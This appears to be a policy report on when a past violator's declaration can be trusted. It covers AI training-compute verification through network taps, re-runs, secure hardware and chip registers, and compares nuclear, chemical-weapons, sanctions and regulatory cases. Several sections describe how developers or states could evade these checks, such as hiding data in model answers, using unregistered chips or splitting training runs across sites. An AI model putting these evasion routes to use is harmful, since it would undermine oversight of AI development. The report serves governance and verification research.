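Taps on the network links leaving the data centre would make it hard for the owner to get the results of a secret training run out unnoticed, though they would not directly reveal the run itself. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that they would add less than 0.01% to the upfront cost of a data centre, or under $1 million for one that costs $10 billion. Taps on the links between chips inside the building would reveal more about training, but those links carry far more data.

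Nobody has built the complete device. A software simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits a second. A single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built similar traffic filters that work at full speed, so the speed gap looks like a solvable engineering problem. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months.

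A harder problem is that an owner might hide information in the model's answers. In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues tested a defence against this on a 30-billion-parameter model. Cankaya and colleagues report that it cut the amount a cheater could hide to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. They still regard hidden information as the largest remaining weakness, because a big data centre produces so many answers.

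Inspectors could also try to recognise training from outside the chips. Large training runs need chips to exchange data constantly, which affects power use and network traffic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of a 2024 study by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart suggests letting inspectors observe sample workloads first to learn what harmless use looks like. The institute believes that powerful AI built under current conditions would probably kill everyone, and wants governments to be able to verify a halt.

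In one demonstration, Hausenloy and Li gave an AI model readings of power, memory use and temperature, and it classified the work as training or answering questions. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, describes the demonstration but gives no error rate. MIRI warns that indirect methods like this are hard to make reliable against someone trying to fool them. Such methods are probably most useful for deciding which data centres to examine more closely.

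### When honest runs disagree

An honest developer can also fail a re-run, because chips round numbers as they calculate, so the result depends on the order of the additions. A calculator that keeps only three significant digits would calculate 1,000 + 4 + 4 as 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it started with 4 + 4, it would get 1,010. Chips may add numbers in a different order on each run, and over thousands of training steps the small differences can grow.

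Inspectors can accept results that are close enough, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* proposes. They must then trade missed cheating against false alarms, as the IAEA does with its threshold, and the trade-off gets worse with more checks. If each check has a one-in-10,000 chance of flagging an honest record, 3,000 checks have a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

Removing the differences altogether would be better. Cankaya argues that inspectors can reproduce the arithmetic exactly if the owner logs a few details, such as the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips shared the work and how many requests they processed at once. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a four-billion-parameter model answering questions, but the software still needs to become much faster. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software meant to make a large commercial model's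 calculations repeatable with little loss of speed. If other developers adopted something similar, inspectors could insist on exact matches.

Declared and measured compute can also differ when the developer is honest. Scher and Thiergart's full study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), notes that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A developer might therefore declare 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, which would show up as a large gap in compute accounting. Inspectors could confirm this explanation by re-running a few segments of the training and measuring how much the chips repeat.

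Equipment also breaks down. Cankaya and colleagues used failure rates from Meta's training of Llama 3 to estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. Inspectors will therefore see interrupted work and incomplete records even at a compliant site. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch and when to call it a violation, because otherwise a cheater could blame every mismatch on faulty equipment. Cankaya and colleagues leave that procedure largely to negotiators.

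### Keeping secrets from the inspector

Whoever re-runs a training segment has to handle the weights, data and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A government may also use the same chips for military or intelligence work.

Shavit suggests doing the checks at a computing site that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer first gives the inspector only hashes of the transcript. It then brings the real files to the site, where the computers check them against the hashes, re-run the chosen segments and report whether the developer passed. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) also propose a data centre that both sides have verified. They deliberately assume that an agreement might have to cover even military uses of AI.

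The two sides would still have to agree on whose computers to install in the owner's data centre. Cankaya proposes at least three small clusters, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All the clusters receive the same data, and no verdict leaves the site unless they agree.

Re-running a large model takes fast commercial chips, which the inspector may not trust. A simple device that the inspector does trust can send such a chip the inputs without the developer's declared answer, so the chip has to do the calculation and can't just copy the answer.

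*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* also considers letting the owner do the re-run inside an enclosure that the inspector controls, or letting the inspector do it inside one that the owner controls. Its third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a calculation produced a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. The owner's secrets would then never reach the inspector's equipment.

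Such proofs are slow. According to Cankaya, researchers took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would take about 28 days on one chip, or less than seven hours on 100 chips. That is practical for a small model, but the largest models are far bigger. The proofs also use whole numbers instead of a chip's usual rounded arithmetic, so they don't reproduce its results exactly.

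None of these methods conceals a data centre's location. A government expecting a war may be reluctant to reveal it, for the same reason that Iran is reluctant to reveal where its uranium is.

### Hardware in the owner's hands

Shavit's system relies on chips to keep accurate records in a building that the suspected party controls. Shavit concedes that a well-resourced owner with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's protections, but expects most attempts to leave damage that inspectors could find. Remote reports from the chips are therefore not enough without physical inspection.

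*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding secure processors that would issue receipts for the work done on AI chips. An inspector could then confirm a claim about a training run without seeing the model. But the proposal leaves open how to ensure that no extra computation runs alongside the declared work.

Rival governments also have to worry about who made the hardware. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and managed it only with extremely simple circuits. The MIRI design therefore does not rely on any chip that both sides must trust. The inspector's tap sends its hashes through an optical fibre, and a piece of fused glass splits the light so that the owner receives the same signal and can confirm that nothing else is leaving. Both sides can examine the glass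 under a microscope.

This arrangement needs a building where cameras, sensors or guards would have to monitor the equipment and everyone who enters for as long as the agreement lasts. Continuity of knowledge matters here as much as it did in Iran, because inspectors could not reliably reconstruct the traffic from a month when the taps were off.

Engineers at Amodo Design have started testing a different safeguard, which fills a machine's memory with random data and then requests parts of that data. If the machine can return all of it promptly, it has no room left for an undeclared model. Cankaya describes the experiments as early-stage.

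### Chips that nobody registered

Inspectors can't read hashes or tap traffic from chips they don't know about, so a developer could train a model on such chips undetected by these checks. The Super Micro case gives an idea of the scale. The servers that allegedly went to China in about three weeks would contain some 10,000 chips, based on the earlier estimate of the number of servers. If these chips performed like the H100s in the Commission's example, they would reach the EU's threshold in about four weeks.

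Few factories make advanced chips, so governments could register new chips fairly reliably. Older chips are harder to register. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands, many without the necessary security features and some in places governments might never find. These chips will matter less as faster ones replace them, but every year without a register adds more chips to trace.

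The amount of compute needed for a given capability also keeps falling as developers improve their methods. If a dangerous capability that once took 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP later takes only 10^25, governments have to lower the limit, and inspectors have to examine about 13 times as many chips. In Shavit's example of an owner with 100,000 chips, inspections rise from 60 a year to 771. Eventually the training run may be small enough to do on unregistered or ordinary chips, and then inspections of registered chips won't find it.

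Harack and colleagues assume this progress may be rapid, and that developers will be able to spread a large training run across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors can't concentrate on the few biggest sites. Late detection is also less useful than it is for uranium, because the owner may already have copied the finished model and inspectors have no stockpile to remove.

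### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

People may reveal hidden chips that no technical check can reach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. Three of them depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The other three are security features in chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things such as power use. In principle, each layer could verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to get past all six.

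A large training run involves many people. If 200 employees know about a secret run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With only 13 people, the size of the ZTE team that deleted the Iranian records, the chance is 12%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but a government can choose loyal staff and threaten them. Baker and colleagues therefore judge the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, although they are simple and need no new technology.

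Inspectors can check employees' accounts of a project's dates, size and purpose against each other and against the logs. In Iraq, some witnesses were visibly afraid of the officials sitting beside them, so private interviews would be worth insisting on. Intelligence agencies can look for hidden data centres without the suspect's permission, but other countries may find it hard to assess their evidence, as happens when North Korea's critics cite an unnamed government.

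The verification layers may be less independent than they look when the suspect is a government, because it can control the buildings, the staff and the investigators. Evidence from staff is still the best complement to network taps, since an employee may know about a data centre that has no taps.

### How soon inspectors could use these methods

The proposals depend on different things, and their authors disagree about how soon they could work:

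| Proposal | What it mainly depends on | Possible timing |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Secure chips, a register of owners and a trusted computing site | No date; several technical problems remain open |
| Scher and Thiergart | A mixture of inspections, activity logs, re-running and secure chips | Inspections almost immediately; compute accounting in under a year, with medium feasibility |
| Baker and colleagues | Six layers that support one another | Staff-based methods first; technical layers after substantial research |
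| Harack and colleagues | Special hardware in data centres and a jointly verified site | Not possible today; possible after five years of serious effort |
| Cankaya | Network taps, guarded buildings and separate computers for each side | Weeks or months to deploy |

Cankaya's timing is a design goal, as is the working paper's cost target of less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. The design uses mostly existing components, but someone still has to combine them, attack the result and fix what fails. Five years of serious effort seems a more realistic estimate for a treaty between rivals, partly because Harack and colleagues chose pessimistic assumptions. Even after five years, they expect only limited success in verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons.

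Cankaya also argues that total training compute is too coarse a measure for a serious agreement, because it gives little information about what a model can do or how people use it. The taps and re-runs are therefore meant to identify individual pieces of work. Inspectors could then check many more rules, but they would also have access to much more sensitive material. A regulator that only wants to know whether a model's training passed 10^25 FLOP could manage with less access.

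MIRI says that some of these tools would be overkill within a single country, since companies are usually less willing than rival governments to break the law. The European Commission, for example, could ask a developer to keep a transcript and re-run 59 segments in front of an examiner. Neither side would need new chips or a neutral data centre, but the examiner would have to rely on the developer for the list of its training runs and chips, which is riskier with a company like ZTE.

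## When a past violator's declaration can be relied on

A regulator has good reason to rely on a past violator's declaration if a lie would probably be discovered and would then leave the party worse off than telling the truth. The parties in the earlier cases were rarely in that position. Some faced severe penalties but had little risk of being caught, and others had reason to think that an admission would hurt them as much as a lie.

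### The cases side by side

| Case | What the party declared | Who could check it against independent data | Did the checker depend on the party? | Cost of a false statement | Cost of an honest admission | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | No banned weapons left | UNSCOM, with suppliers' records and samples | Yes, for access | Continued sanctions, later war | Reopened files and no relief | False for years; essentially true on weapons stocks in 2002, but several governments rejected it |
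| South Africa, 1991–93 | All its nuclear material | The IAEA, with operating logs and measurable waste | Yes, for access and archives | Never tested | Small, because the earlier figures stood | The IAEA accepted it within about two years |
| Iran, from 2016 | Its uranium and centrifuges | The IAEA, with its own instruments and cameras | Yes; Iran ended much of the access in 2021 | Return of UN sanctions | New questions about old work; later, a target list for an enemy | Inspectors verified the main limits until 2019 but can't locate the uranium now |
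| Syria under Assad | All its chemical weapons | The OPCW, with samples but few documents | Yes, for access | Loss of its vote | Proof of earlier lies | False; inspectors found bombs after the government fell |
| Fuel suppliers to North Korea | Barrels delivered | The UN panel, with satellite images and ship tracks | Yes; Russia could veto its renewal | Almost nothing | An earlier halt to deliveries | Declared totals far too low |
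| Traders in Russian oil | A price within the cap | Researchers, with customs data; insurers saw only market prices | Insurers earned money from the trade | Blacklisting, for a few | Loss of Western ships and insurance | False attestations common in 2023 |
| ZTE, 2016–18 | Discipline of 39 employees | The US export bureau, with payroll records | No, apart from needing ZTE's records | A ban that threatened the company | The same ban | False; cooperation later improved, unevenly |
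| Buyer of Super Micro servers | That it was the end user | Landlords, power companies and the manufacturer, but auditors looked at boxes | Some auditors worked for the seller | Criminal charges against three people | Loss of the servers | Alleged diversion of at least $510 million of servers |
| AI developers in the EU | Training compute | The Commission, with chip and electricity records | Partly, for the developer's records | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Extra legal duties | No public test yet |

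South Africa's declarations, and Iran's between 2016 and 2019, came closest to being reliable. In both countries, inspectors could measure the declared material themselves. The size of the penalty is a poorer guide to reliability, since Iraq faced one of the heaviest penalties in the table and still filed false declarations for years.

Nine cases can't show which factor mattered most, because they differ in too many ways and most are known only through failures. Economists and game theorists have studied the incentives separately, and researchers have run an experiment in one Indian state.

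### When honesty pays

Suppose a party gains g from a violation that nobody detects and loses F if inspectors catch it. If P is the detection probability, cheating brings an expected gain of (1 − P) × g and an expected loss of P × F. The party does better by complying when the loss is larger, which happens when

P > g / (g + F)

If g is 10 and F is 90, inspectors need to catch only a little over 10% of violations. If a law caps F at 10, they need to catch more than half. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same threshold for a state that has signed an arms control treaty.

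To compare the AI laws using the formula, suppose a developer would gain 27 million, in dollars or euros, by hiding a training run, and has nothing to lose but the fine. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat violation, so the developer would comply only if the detection probability exceeded 96% in the first case and 90% in the second. At these sums, the higher penalty for repeat violations makes little difference. The EU can fine a developer 3% of its turnover, which is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and this lowers the threshold to about 8%.

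The calculation is much less reliable for states. Nobody can quantify what a government gains from a secret weapon, and F depends on whether other governments will agree to act. A government already under full sanctions may also have little left to lose.

Avenhaus adds false alarms to the model, so a compliant state is sometimes punished for a violation it did not commit. Suppose an honest party has a 20% chance of a wrongful accusation that would mean a loss of 50. Honesty then has an expected loss of 10, and the threshold in the first example doubles from 10% to 20%. Regulators are more willing to accuse a party with a record, so a past violator may need closer checking to keep it honest, partly because nobody believes it when it is honest, as in the extreme case of Iraq in 2002.

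A check can deter violations even when a clean result is weak evidence of compliance. If the gain from cheating (g) is 10 and the penalty (F) is 90, a check that catches 15% of violations makes the expected penalty larger than the gain. But if a regulator thought a party was 60% likely to be violating, a clean result from that check would lower the estimate only to 56%. The regulator can then rely on the declaration only if it trusts its estimates of g and F.

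That trust is harder to justify with a past violator. The party broke the rules once when the regulator presumably thought the penalties were adequate, so the regulator may have misjudged what the party stood to gain or who inside it was deciding. ZTE lied about a few bonuses, even though any sensible estimate of g and F would have implied that it wouldn't. Regulators should therefore put more weight on what they can detect and less on what such a party ought rationally to do.

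### Why full trust doesn't last

Checking costs money, so an inspector who was certain that a party complied would stop checking. The party could then cheat safely, which would give the inspector a reason to resume checking and the party a reason to comply again. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the models of this contest that economists and mathematicians have built since the 1960s. In these models, the inspected party can manipulate the data the inspector sees, so ordinary statistics are not enough.

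The usual solution is for both sides to act unpredictably. Avenhaus illustrates it with ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. With invented figures, the fare is €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs €1.50. If inspectors check 5% of passengers, a fare dodger expects to pay €3 in fines, the same as the fare, so dodging brings no advantage. If 2.5% of passengers dodge, each check brings in €1.50 on average, which exactly covers its cost. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, but some passengers still cheat.

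Heavier fines do not always reduce cheating in such models. In a version by the political scientist George Tsebelis, which Spengler (2012) summarises in conference slides, a higher penalty leads inspectors to check less often and leaves the rate of violation unchanged. In the Munich model, a higher fine reduces fare dodging because the transport authority keeps the money and so has more reason to check. The effect of a fine therefore depends on what the inspector gains from finding a violation as well as what the violator loses.

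Munich checked tickets at roughly the rate in the model, but fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. One reason, according to Avenhaus, is that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time to avoid them. Parties with a history of deceiving inspectors may also have learned how to avoid checks.

An inspector can do better by announcing a policy of random checks and keeping to it whatever the party does. Avenhaus shows that when false alarms are possible, an inspector who is free to skip verification can't keep a state fully honest. The state complies if the inspector always verifies and credibly announces how sensitive its alarm will be.

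Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extends this to a series of inspections. Suppose an inspector can visit once in two months, the party can see whether the visit has happened, and the penalty equals the gain from cheating. The inspector should visit in the first month with a probability of one third. Cheating at once is then worth a third of the full gain on average, and so is waiting to cheat in the second month only if the visit has already happened. If the inspector instead chose each month with equal probability, the visit would be used up in the first month half the time, and the party could then cheat freely in the second.

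If the inspector commits to such a schedule, the party complies while any visits remain, but nothing restrains it after the last one. An inspectorate should therefore not let the party know when inspections will end, but governments often publish the date. ZTE's cooperation declined in the final year of its probation, and Iran knew the year each limit on its programme would end.

The models also assume that the inspected party has to let the inspector in. A company on probation does, but a state can expel its inspectors, as North Korea did, or pass a law against cooperating with them, as Iran did. An inspectorate that depends on its members for money also has difficulty committing to inspections. The OPCW can hardly promise regular visits to Syria while it is missing a quarter of its budget.

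### When a violator gains by reporting itself

A violator that stays silent risks the full penalty, F, with probability P. If it confesses, it pays a smaller penalty, r, for certain. In the model by Kaplow and Shavell it confesses when

r ≤ P × F

A violator with a 30% chance of being caught and fined $100 million expects to lose $30 million by keeping quiet, so it should confess if that costs $30 million or less. A regulator that takes only 20% off the penalty will get no confession, because confessing would still cost $80 million. Kaplow and Shavell thought actual reductions were often too small. They also pointed out that some violators underestimate the risk of being caught, some have good reason to think it low, and others don't know they have broken a rule.

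The penalty reduction for admitting a violation should be largest when the authorities have little evidence, because the violator then has the best chance of escaping punishment by staying silent. Iraq, for example, mostly admitted to UN inspectors what they could already prove. An admission that gives inspectors new information should reduce the penalty more than one made after they have found the documents.

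When the model includes several offences of differing gravity, the authority is most likely to examine people who report no offence. Serious violators are most tempted to declare full compliance, so that declaration needs the most checking. A regulator that concentrates on parties that have just admitted an offence therefore has the wrong priority, though it may still need to check whether the admission is complete.

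Past violators have an extra reason to stay silent, because a new confession may expose an old false declaration. Suppose the regulator offers the same discount on the violation, from $100 million to $30 million, but adds an undiscounted $40 million penalty for the earlier lie. Confession now costs $70 million, while silence, with a 30% chance of exposure, costs an expected $42 million (30% of $140 million), so the violator stays silent. It would confess only if the chance of exposure reached 50%. Discounting the penalty for the old lie as well would solve this, but a regulator that does so repeatedly lowers the expected penalty for the first lie.

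Several of the model's assumptions fail for states. No single authority can promise a government a fixed r, since one permanent member of the Security Council may be able to block relief. A leader who admits to secret weapons may also fear losing power, which no discount can offset. In the model, a confession settles the matter, but Iraq's admissions in 1995 led inspectors to reopen files that were almost closed. This is one side of what Braut-Hegghammer calls the cheater's dilemma. Violators in the model also know what they have done, which wasn't true of Syria's new government.

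When inspectors watch everyone continuously, confessions save them little effort. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of police posted at a roadside, who have to stay there even if some drivers report themselves. Similarly, an inspectorate should not expect honest admissions to let it remove cameras from a centrifuge workshop or taps from a data centre's cables.

### What American companies disclose

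The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered a bargain of this kind since 1995. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) describes the terms. A company must find the violation through its own audit or a similar internal review, and report it within 21 days and before the agency announces an inspection. It normally has 60 days to correct the problem. The agency then waives the punitive part of the penalty but still recovers whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, so that companies can't profit by violating first and confessing later.

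The bargain excludes repeat violators. A plant can't use it for a violation closely related to one it committed in the previous three years, or to one that occurred at another plant with the same owner in the previous five. This prevents companies from treating the waiver as a routine discount, but it also gives the companies whose confessions would be most informative the least encouragement to confess.

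About 1,500 facilities disclosed violations in 2005, out of some 1.1 million that the agency regulated. The agency inspected or evaluated 21,000 that year. Among disclosures from 2001 to 2005 for which Stafford could find penalty figures, 97% received a complete waiver, so a lack of leniency doesn't explain why so few facilities disclosed. A low risk of being caught might explain it, and many companies may have had nothing to report.

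The early disclosures were also mostly minor. Stafford cites work by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, who found that most of those made between 1994 and 1999 concerned reporting and record-keeping. They speculated that some companies were admitting small violations to cover up others. Stafford's earlier research found that disclosure reduced a plant's chance of a later inspection, which would make this tactic worthwhile. In another study, she found no significant sign that the federal policy had affected overall compliance with hazardous waste rules.

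In Stafford's 2008 model, lighter inspection in return for disclosure encourages companies to look for accidental violations and report them. But under reasonable assumptions, disclosure can also substitute for deliberate compliance, because fewer inspections make it safer for a company to cheat elsewhere. Regulators should therefore reward an admission with a lower penalty rather than fewer inspections, particularly if the party has lied before.

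### Inspecting past violators more often

American companies have often complied with pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines small. Cason and Ganghadaran (2006) note that this is hard to explain if a company's penalty depends only on its current conduct. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation based on the company's past record. As Stafford describes his model, the regulator inspects one group of companies more often than the rest. Companies join this group when inspectors find them in violation, and may leave it when inspectors find them compliant.

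Suppose complying costs a company 10 a year and the law limits the fine to 20. If the regulator can inspect 16% of companies a year and treats them all alike, a violator expects to pay about 3, so nobody complies. Suppose instead that the regulator inspects 10% of the ordinary group and 45% of the watched group, and that a watched company returns to the ordinary group as soon as it passes an inspection. A watched company that violates expects to pay 9, still less than the cost of complying. But if it complies, it has a 45% chance of moving to the ordinary group, where a violator expects to pay only 2 a year. That chance is worth about 3 in the next year alone, while complying costs only 1 more than violating, so the company complies.

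In the long run, about 18% of companies would be in the watched group, and compliance would rise from zero to 18% with the same number of inspections as before. The weakness is that companies in this example comply only while the regulator is watching them closely. They do so to earn their way out of the group, after which they violate again with less risk of being caught.

A regulator that wants less pollution on average may accept rewarding good conduct with fewer inspections. Doing the same for a government that once had a secret weapons programme would be dangerous, because a single undetected violation may be enough. Good conduct by such a government should instead be rewarded with benefits such as trade or the return of frozen money, and inspections should be relaxed last.

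Stafford reports that research on American pulp and paper mills found enforcement broadly consistent with Harrington's model. Critics reply that his scheme does not minimise the cost of controlling pollution and that the results may not hold if companies' costs or the available information differ. *Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation, in which the agency tolerates some violations to get more compliance elsewhere. Governments may have done something similar with Iran in 2015, when they closed the inquiry into its past weapons work.

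Regulators can also raise the penalty for a second offence. Dana (2001) cites US sentencing data indicating that organisations receive heavier criminal sanctions when they reoffend. If F rises from 90 to 180 and g stays at 10, the detection threshold falls from 10% to about 5%. But a regulator must be able to afford to carry out its threats. Shimshack and Ward (2019) used Clean Water Act data to study how an agency should divide its effort between frequent and infrequent violators. They point out that threats cost less when the agency has to carry them out less often. The law also limits how far penalties can rise. By 2022 the court supervising ZTE could not impose any more probation or fines.

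Harrington's watched group, in which past violators face extra inspections, often doesn't work for states because they can refuse those inspections. The IAEA would like to inspect Iran more closely than most countries but can hardly inspect it at all. Small traders are hard to identify, because an oil trader with a bad record can close one company and open another. The model fits companies like ZTE best, because a regulator knows where to find them and they can't easily change their names.

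### Who hires the auditor

The best evidence on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where large polluters have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Plants chose and paid their own auditors. Over two years, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, selected at random, while the rest kept the old system (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

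The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Plants under the old system paid an average of about 24,000, which was less than it usually cost to take and analyse the samples.
- Engineering colleges that would never audit these plants themselves repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
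- In the second year the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

To measure honesty under the old system, the researchers had the same colleges take readings at some of the remaining plants, without telling the auditors. The auditors had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of cases. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low ones.

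Auditors at the reformed plants were 23 percentage points less likely to report compliance falsely, a fall of about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully about plants assigned to them than about plants that had hired them. This is strong evidence that the arrangement mattered, and not just the auditors' character.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. More truthful reports therefore led plants to pollute less, probably because the regulator reading them had real power to penalise polluters.

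Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because a plant could still bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors known for leniency would still win business if plants chose their own. The old system already had formal safeguards, including a limit of three consecutive years with one auditor and the threat of losing the licence, but false reporting was still widespread.

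The experiment tested correctness much more than completeness. In each year, roughly 30% of the plants submitted no audit, and the reform had no clear effect on that share. Some of those plants may not have had to submit one, but better auditors can improve only the reports that are filed. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, and no international inspectorate has that kind of power over a state.

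The findings apply most directly to companies. US export controls let chip exporters choose their own testing laboratories. With a modest change to existing rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security could assign laboratories and auditors at random, pay them from a fund that exporters finance, and have someone else repeat one test in five.

### Six conditions for relying on a declaration

The theory, the experiment and the cases point to six conditions for relying on a past violator's declaration. A regulator needs independent data, a real test, an independent checker and an unbroken record to raise the chance of exposing a lie. It also needs a credible penalty for exposed lies, and a reward for admission so that a violator can bear to tell the truth. At least one case supports each condition, and at least one casts doubt on it.

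One condition for relying on a past violator's declaration is **independent data on the same fact**. South Africa's case supports this, because inspectors could compare its declared uranium with operating logs and with waste that was still in storage. But such data is useful only to someone with the authority to use it. For years, satellite images contradicted the declared totals in the fuel reports on North Korea, and the UN committee never acted on the better figure.

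One condition for relying on a past violator's declaration is a test of the item itself, not just its label. The warehouses of dummy servers are the clearest evidence for this. The ZTE case fits this condition less well, because the bureau exposed ZTE's false letters by asking for paperwork. Records can replace a physical test when the declaration is about payments or reprimands and other people hold copies that would contradict a forgery.

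**The party cannot choose or remove the checker.** Gujarat supports the condition on choosing, and Russia's veto of the North Korea panel supports the condition on removal. But South Africa could have shut inspectors out at any time, and they still reached a sound conclusion. An inspectorate that depends on a state's consent can do good work while the consent lasts. It should collect what it needs early, because no agreement can fully guarantee that a sovereign state will let it stay.

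**A credible penalty.** ZTE cooperated better after the bureau carried out its threat. In Iran, by contrast, UN sanctions returned in 2025 as the agreement provided, and inspectors' access has shrunk further since, though the bombing makes it hard to tell how much the sanctions contributed. A suspended penalty has the most influence before regulators impose it, so one they can impose in parts, like ZTE's escrow, stays useful longer.

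One condition for relying on a past violator's declaration is that honest admission is rewarded. Syria's case supports this, since its new government regained its vote soon after disclosing hidden facilities. Libya's case casts some doubt on it, because Gaddafi won credit for disarming while he kept some of his chemical weapons. A party can be rewarded for a partial confession, so regulators should withhold part of the reward until they have tested whether the confession is complete.

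One condition for relying on a declaration is **an unbroken record** of monitoring. In Iran, inspectors could account for the uranium they had monitored continuously until the strikes of 2025, but not for centrifuges once monitoring of those had ended. South Africa is a partial exception, because inspectors later reconstructed its nuclear history from logs and enrichment waste. Where an activity leaves no such traces, a gap in the record is probably permanent.

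Penalties and rewards work only if the regulator has independent data and a real test. If inspectors have no chance of exposing a lie, the expected penalty is zero however large F is, and a violator has no reason to accept even a generous offer for confessing. Penalties and rewards can partly replace each other, because a violator compares what it would lose by confessing with what it expects to lose by staying silent, and a regulator can change either.

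Even if all six hold, a regulator should rely on a past violator's declaration only for the facts that the checks cover. Inspectors could rely on Iran's figures for uranium at its declared plants in 2018 without relying on its account of undeclared sites.

### Which conditions AI developers could meet today

In the EU, a declaration of training compute could already meet two of the six conditions. The Commission chooses its own examiners, and a developer can't dismiss them. A fine of 3% of turnover is large enough to deter most companies if the chance of exposure is at least moderate. California and New York have much weaker penalties.

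Independent data exists, but nobody has publicly used it. Chip makers know what they sold, cloud companies know what they rented out, and power companies have meter readings. The Commission could compare these records with a developer's figure for any data centre it knows about. The check would be rough, because utilisation is uncertain and chips do other work, but it would expose a declaration that was wrong by a factor of five or ten.

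A developer's declaration about a training run can be tested in principle, but the method is unproven at full scale. Researchers have re-run segments of training for small models and detected false training histories. The Commission would need to request a training transcript before the run begins, because the developer may otherwise delete records the examiner needs.

Rewarding honest admission would probably be the easiest condition to meet. The Commission could announce a small fixed fine for any developer that corrects a compute figure before anyone asks about it, and a much larger one for a figure examiners find to be false. It would be best to announce this before the first known violation, while a correction is unlikely to expose a string of earlier lies.

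An unbroken record of chips and training runs is the condition furthest from being met. No government has a complete register of advanced chips, and training leaves only files that the developer can delete, unlike uranium processing, which leaves physical waste. Developers and cloud companies could start keeping tamper-evident logs for new chips and training runs, but those logs would not cover models that already exist.

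A declaration between rival governments would meet almost none of the conditions today. Neither side has agreed to let the other's inspectors into its data centres, and the network taps that might make inspection tolerable exist only as designs and simulations. Each government would also have to decide how to respond if the other's declaration proved false, and the cases of Iraq and Iran suggest making that decision before the first inspection.
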